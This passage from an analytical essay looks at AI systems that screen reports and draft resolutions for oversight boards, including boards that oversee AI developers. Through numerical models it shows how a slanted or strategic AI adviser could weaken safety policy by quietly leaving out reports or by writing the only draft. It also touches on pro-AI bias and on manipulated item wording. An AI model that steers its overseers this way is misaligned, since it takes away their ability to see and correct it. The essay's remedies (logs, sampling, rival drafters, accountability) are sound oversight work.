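Parts of this arrangement exist, although apparently no oversight board has given all three jobs to one system. Among company boards, Lloyds Banking Group seems to come closest. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that its directors and executives use an AI agent for agenda planning and for analysis before high-level meetings. The bank told Retail Banker International only that it was trialling AI tools to help people prepare for discussions. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that company secretaries, who usually assemble a board's papers, use AI to plan agendas and condense long documents.

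It is hard to tell how common this is. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 71 percent of governance professionals at US public companies didn't know whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months. Boards that did use it mostly used it to review reports, summarise papers and prepare questions, and few seem to have used it to set agendas. Yet in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82 percent of 104 directors said they had used generative AI in their board work over a similar period. The samples differ, but many directors are probably using AI without telling the people who run their meetings. Comments in the Deloitte survey also suggest that management sometimes uses AI to prepare the board's materials. A board could therefore come to depend on an AI system's selection of material without having decided to.

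The best-documented case of AI screening comes from the "la Caixa" Foundation, a research funder in Barcelona. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz of the foundation describe how its algorithm picks out immature grant proposals before peer review and recommends that a human overseer exclude them. In one round, the system flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals, according to a summary of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two human reviewers reinstated 46, or 38 percent, and the other 76 did not go on to peer review.

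US regulators use AI both to help select what to review and to draft rules. A pilot programme at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it to identify low-risk facilities for shorter inspections, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). The FDA also expects its AI tool, Elsa, to become the main way staff access the agency's data, though it says human experts verify the tool's work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The Treasury has reported a tool that can both identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

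Legislatures have mostly used AI for clerical work. The German Bundestag's applications include transcription, search and keywording (Albin, 2026, *From AI Use Cases to AI Transformation*). The UK House of Commons has a search tool that helps staff spot duplicate written questions, and the House of Lords is testing AI summaries of the evidence that committees receive (Davies, 2026, *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*).

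An Italian application comes closer to agenda control. The IPU's *Automatic sequencing of the voting order on amendments* (2024) describes how Senate staff can use an AI system to calculate the order of votes and then adjust it. Voting order can decide the result when majority preferences form a cycle. *Can AI Strengthen Democracy?* (Vigano and Gambacciani, 2026) notes that the Speaker keeps full authority over the final order.

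### How language models select and rank

Researchers have found several biases in AI models that could affect an agenda, although they tested the models on constructed tasks rather than board papers. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with human cognitive biases in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of judgment and decision situations. Larger models reduced this behaviour by up to 39.5 percent and more specific prompts by up to 14.9 percent, so newer systems may well do better. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) is part of the research on position bias, in which a model's choice depends on the order of the options. An adviser with this bias might overlook a report because of its place in the pile.

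An item's wording can matter as well as its position. *BiasBusters* (2025), which examines how models choose among software tools, cites evidence that they can become more likely to choose tools with manipulated descriptions. By analogy, a department that learned which titles the adviser ranks highly could move its own business up the agenda, or title an embarrassing report so that the adviser ranks it low.

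The board of an AI developer may also have to worry that its AI adviser favors AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models systematically rank AI-related options above other plausible ones when they give advice on subjects such as investments and careers. Any such preference might not carry over to decisions about restricting AI, but a board would want to test for it before letting a model choose which complaints about the developer get a hearing.

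### Where the models fit

How far the setter and gatekeeper models apply depends on the board's rules and habits. If members can rewrite a resolution at the meeting, the adviser can keep subjects off the agenda but cannot dictate the result once a subject is on it. But members who receive a draft minutes before a vote may have little choice but to accept or reject it. Directors of Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, described a similar problem in court, arguing that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge was unsympathetic and held that a board can and must control the information it receives.

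The adviser's power also depends on what happens if the board does nothing. A safety rule might stay in force, or a developer's permission to operate might lapse. Members' beliefs about this default matter as much as the default itself. Oregon's school boards, for example, may have gained from voters who overlooked state aid. An adviser that drafts the resolution and writes the briefing on the consequences of rejecting it can influence both the proposal and members' beliefs about the default.

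Unlike with a committee chair, a board may be unable to see what an AI adviser left out, and this is the greatest difference between the two. A bill in Congress has a number, a text and a sponsor who will complain if nothing happens, but a worrying incident report may have no sponsor on the board. House leaders must also consider whether 218 members would sign a petition to force a vote. An adviser whose omissions are invisible faces no such threat, because the right to force an item onto the agenda is of little use to members who don't know what to ask for.

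Star also shows what can happen when people fail to pass information to a board. In March 2026 an Australian court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties over money-laundering risks, partly by failing to bring problems to the board. It cleared seven non-executive directors, as ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* reports. The omissions were human, so the case is only an analogy for an AI adviser. Still, the board had the authority to act on these risks but lacked information that would have prompted it to do so.

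### A scale of caution

Suppose policy towards an AI developer runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a full stop to its work). The median board member wants 50. The adviser selects and drafts proposals as if its ideal were 20.

Policy now stands at 20, and reports arrive that would lead the board to raise it to 50. If the adviser leaves them out, policy stays 30 units below what the median member would want after reading them. The adviser would do the same for any policy between 0 and 50, because each is at least as close to the adviser's preferred policy of 20 as 50 is. If policy stood at 70, the adviser would put the subject on the agenda and the board would lower policy to 50. The board would therefore hear about rules that are too strict but seldom about rules that are too lax. Every item it received could be accurate and important, so members might never suspect a problem.

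Now suppose that only the adviser can draft resolutions, and the developer must stop work unless the board approves one. The median member is 50 units from a full stop and will accept any resolution closer to their own position, so the adviser can get 20 approved. If the default were 55 instead, the median member would be only 5 units from it and would accept nothing below 45.

| Default if the board rejects the draft | Drafts the median member will accept | Outcome | Median member's distance from 50 |
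|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 55 | 45 to 55 | 45 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 20 | 30 |

Making a full stop the default keeps anything risky from proceeding without approval, but it also helps the adviser get a weaker safety policy, just as the threat to close Oregon's schools helped secure larger budgets. Such a strict default does no harm if members can write alternatives, because an open vote would move policy from 100 to 50.

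Members may fear too little caution more than too much. If each unit below 50 bothers the median member twice as much as each unit above it, the lowest the adviser can get is 25 with a default of 100 and 47.5 with a default of 55. The advantage of the moderate default is then smaller but still large.

A moderate default also has a weakness, because somebody has to choose it before the facts are known. Suppose the board receives alarming evidence from a source other than the adviser, and the median member now wants 80. With a moderate default of 55, the adviser drafts nothing and policy stays at 55, which is 25 units too low. With a strict default of 100, the adviser has to offer at least 60, which is only 20 units too low. The strict default is slightly better in an emergency but much worse the rest of the time. With these numbers, and losses proportional to the distance between the policy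 and what the median member wants, it is better on average only if the median member wants 80 in more than five-sixths of cases.

### An adviser without goals

One could fairly object that a language model that ranks reports cannot be an agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's sense, because it has no preferences about what the board decides. Its mistakes would then be a problem of accuracy rather than power.

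When an AI adviser selects reports for an oversight board's agenda, random mistakes tend to balance out, but a systematic slant can influence the board's decisions. Suppose 50 reports support tighter rules, 50 support looser ones, and the agenda has room for 20. An adviser that chooses at random will pass on about 10 of each kind. An adviser that consistently passes on 5 of the first kind and 15 of the second will push the board towards looser rules, whether or not it has any goal. In the gatekeeper model, outcomes depend on which subjects reach a vote, and a systematic slant can affect that selection as much as a motive can.

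Whether an adviser is strategic still matters for drafting. An adviser that always drafts 20, without considering what the board will accept, gets its draft passed when the default is 100. When the default is 55, the board rejects the draft and keeps 55. This leaves the median member 5 units from their ideal, the same distance as if a strategic adviser had offered 45. But a series of rejected drafts would alert the board to the slant, while a strategic adviser would never lose a vote. Slanted selection of reports gives no such warning, because omitting a report never causes a failed vote.

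The adviser can also serve other people's goals. Whoever writes its instructions decides what it treats as important, and the developer under oversight may supply the model. If either shapes the adviser to serve their own goals, the board faces an ordinary agenda setter working through software.

As the objection suggests, AI advisers have a real advantage in that a board can rerun them, whereas nobody can ask a committee chair to choose again with no memory of the first choice. A board can give the adviser the same reports in a different order, or pairs of reports that differ only in whether they favour tighter or looser rules. If the rankings change with the order of the reports or the direction they favour, the adviser has a bias that the board can measure. Asking the adviser about its priorities is a poor substitute for these tests. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards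 Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that language models' stated trust in algorithms and in human experts doesn't match the choices they make between the two.

### Remedies and what each can reach

Most of the possible remedies already have counterparts in legislatures and companies. A remedy's value depends on whether the adviser's power comes from omitting information or from drafting the only resolution. The middle column of the table covers omission, where policy starts at 20 and the board will reconsider it only if members learn of the missing reports. The right-hand column covers drafting the only resolution, where the default is 100 and members know they must decide.

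| Arrangement | Outcome when the adviser omits reports | Outcome when the adviser drafts the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20 | 20 |
| Members can add items and resolutions but not see omissions | 20 | 50 |
| Members can see omissions but not add anything | 20 | 20 |
| Members can see omissions and add items and resolutions | 50 | 50 |

A right for members to add agenda items is the nearest equivalent of a discharge petition, but a board has less reason than the House to require a majority of signatures, because far fewer members compete for time and the request only starts a discussion. If one or two members were enough to add an item, a majority that trusts the adviser would not be able to keep a colleague's concern off the agenda.

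Language-model experiments suggest that the right to make proposals could help, but only if someone uses it to make a good one. In Ali's 60 final games, the proposer often ignored a compromise that another party had requested. Always putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered everyone a gain every time, though Ali did not test that rule with actual votes. In the earlier GPT-4.1 games that required unanimity and involved conflicting interests, however, the other parties did not name the compromise in any of their 24 counteroffers.

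Staff may know about problems that board members do not, so they need a way to reach the board without going through the AI adviser. The Star judgment supports such a route for a general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer. According to the Crown Solicitor's Office's *Legal alert*, a general counsel with access to the board should tell it about foreseeable risks instead of letting the chief executive choose what it hears. A board with an AI adviser could give a safety officer or an auditor the same duty.

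#### Logs and random samples

A full log of excluded items would give the board something like Congress's list of pending bills. Each report should be logged before the adviser handles it, because a log that the adviser writes could have the same gaps as the agenda. The log should also count the reports that the adviser merges as duplicates, since forty similar complaints may need only one agenda item, but members still need to know how many there were.

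The drawback is the log's length, since a board that could read all of it wouldn't need much help from the adviser. The "la Caixa" reviewers could check all 122 flagged proposals, and the check was worth making because they reinstated 46. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* adds that the foundation was exploring ways for excluded applicants to seek redress, which would let the people with the most reason to object do some of the checking. An oversight board could likewise tell people who file reports when the adviser has set theirs aside.

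If there are too many excluded reports to check, the board can have someone read a random sample. Suppose the adviser leaves out 2,000 reports a month and 20 of them reveal a serious problem. A sample of 100 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. If the same pattern continued for a year, monthly samples would almost certainly expose it. But if only one report reveals the problem, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore better at detecting a repeated slant than at finding a single omitted warning. A board could improve its chances by reading every excluded report in a few categories, such as injuries or allegations against senior staff.

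Sampling also helps estimate how often screening excludes items that deserve full review, which ordinary review can't do. Nobody knows how many of the 76 proposals that "la Caixa" rejected at the screening stage would have won funding. The specialists funded 34 of the 638 they saw. At the same rate, about four of the 76 would have succeeded, and presumably fewer if the screening tended to remove weaker proposals. Sending a few rejected proposals to the specialists each year would provide evidence for a better estimate. The FDA could similarly do full inspections of some facilities that its system classifies as low-risk.

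#### Rival drafters

A second drafter helps most if its bias is opposite to the first's. With a default of 100, suppose one adviser drafts as if its ideal were 20 and another as if its ideal were 80. Competition then pulls both drafts towards 50, as it does with rival budget proposals. If the second adviser's ideal is 30 instead, it can draft 30. The first adviser could beat that only with a draft above 30, which would be even further from its own ideal of 20, so the board ends up with 30. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions may both draft 20 and provide no competition.

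Several drafts from one adviser do not replace a draft from a rival. In a simulation in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), an AI mediator writes a set of candidate statements, simulated lawmakers evaluate them, and the mediator uses the feedback to write the next set. The lawmakers have some influence on the statements during the five rounds, but the mediator still writes every option. Birchall reports that a director at one acquisitive company gets a contrary view by asking an AI system to argue against every deal. A board could ask for a rival resolution as well as a critique, so that members have something else to vote for.

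Directors' own AI tools might also give them an alternative to the adviser. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI is reducing boards' dependence on what executives know and choose to present. That is plausible if directors can search the original reports. A tool that reads only the board pack can find contradictions in it and suggest questions, but it will miss whatever the adviser left out.

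#### Who answers for an omission

The court ordered Star Entertainment's former chief executive to pay A$700,000 and its former legal and risk chief to pay A$400,000, and barred them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*. Both have appealed. Penalties like these give executives a reason to tell the board what it needs to know, but a court can't fine or disqualify an AI adviser. A board that uses an AI adviser should therefore make a named person responsible for its instructions, its tests and the review of what the adviser excludes.

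Few companies seem to have gone that far. In the Deloitte survey, 51 percent of public companies had no board-specific policy on AI, and only 8 percent expected directors to have a person review AI output or check its sources and accuracy. The judge in the Star case said that boards should adopt formal policies and criticised unregulated private reliance on AI summaries. But Neely (2026) cautions in *AI in the boardroom* that the legal evidence is still thin, and that the court didn't hold a board liable for using a summary tool. It is unclear how a court would treat directors who never saw a warning because their own AI adviser had filtered it out.
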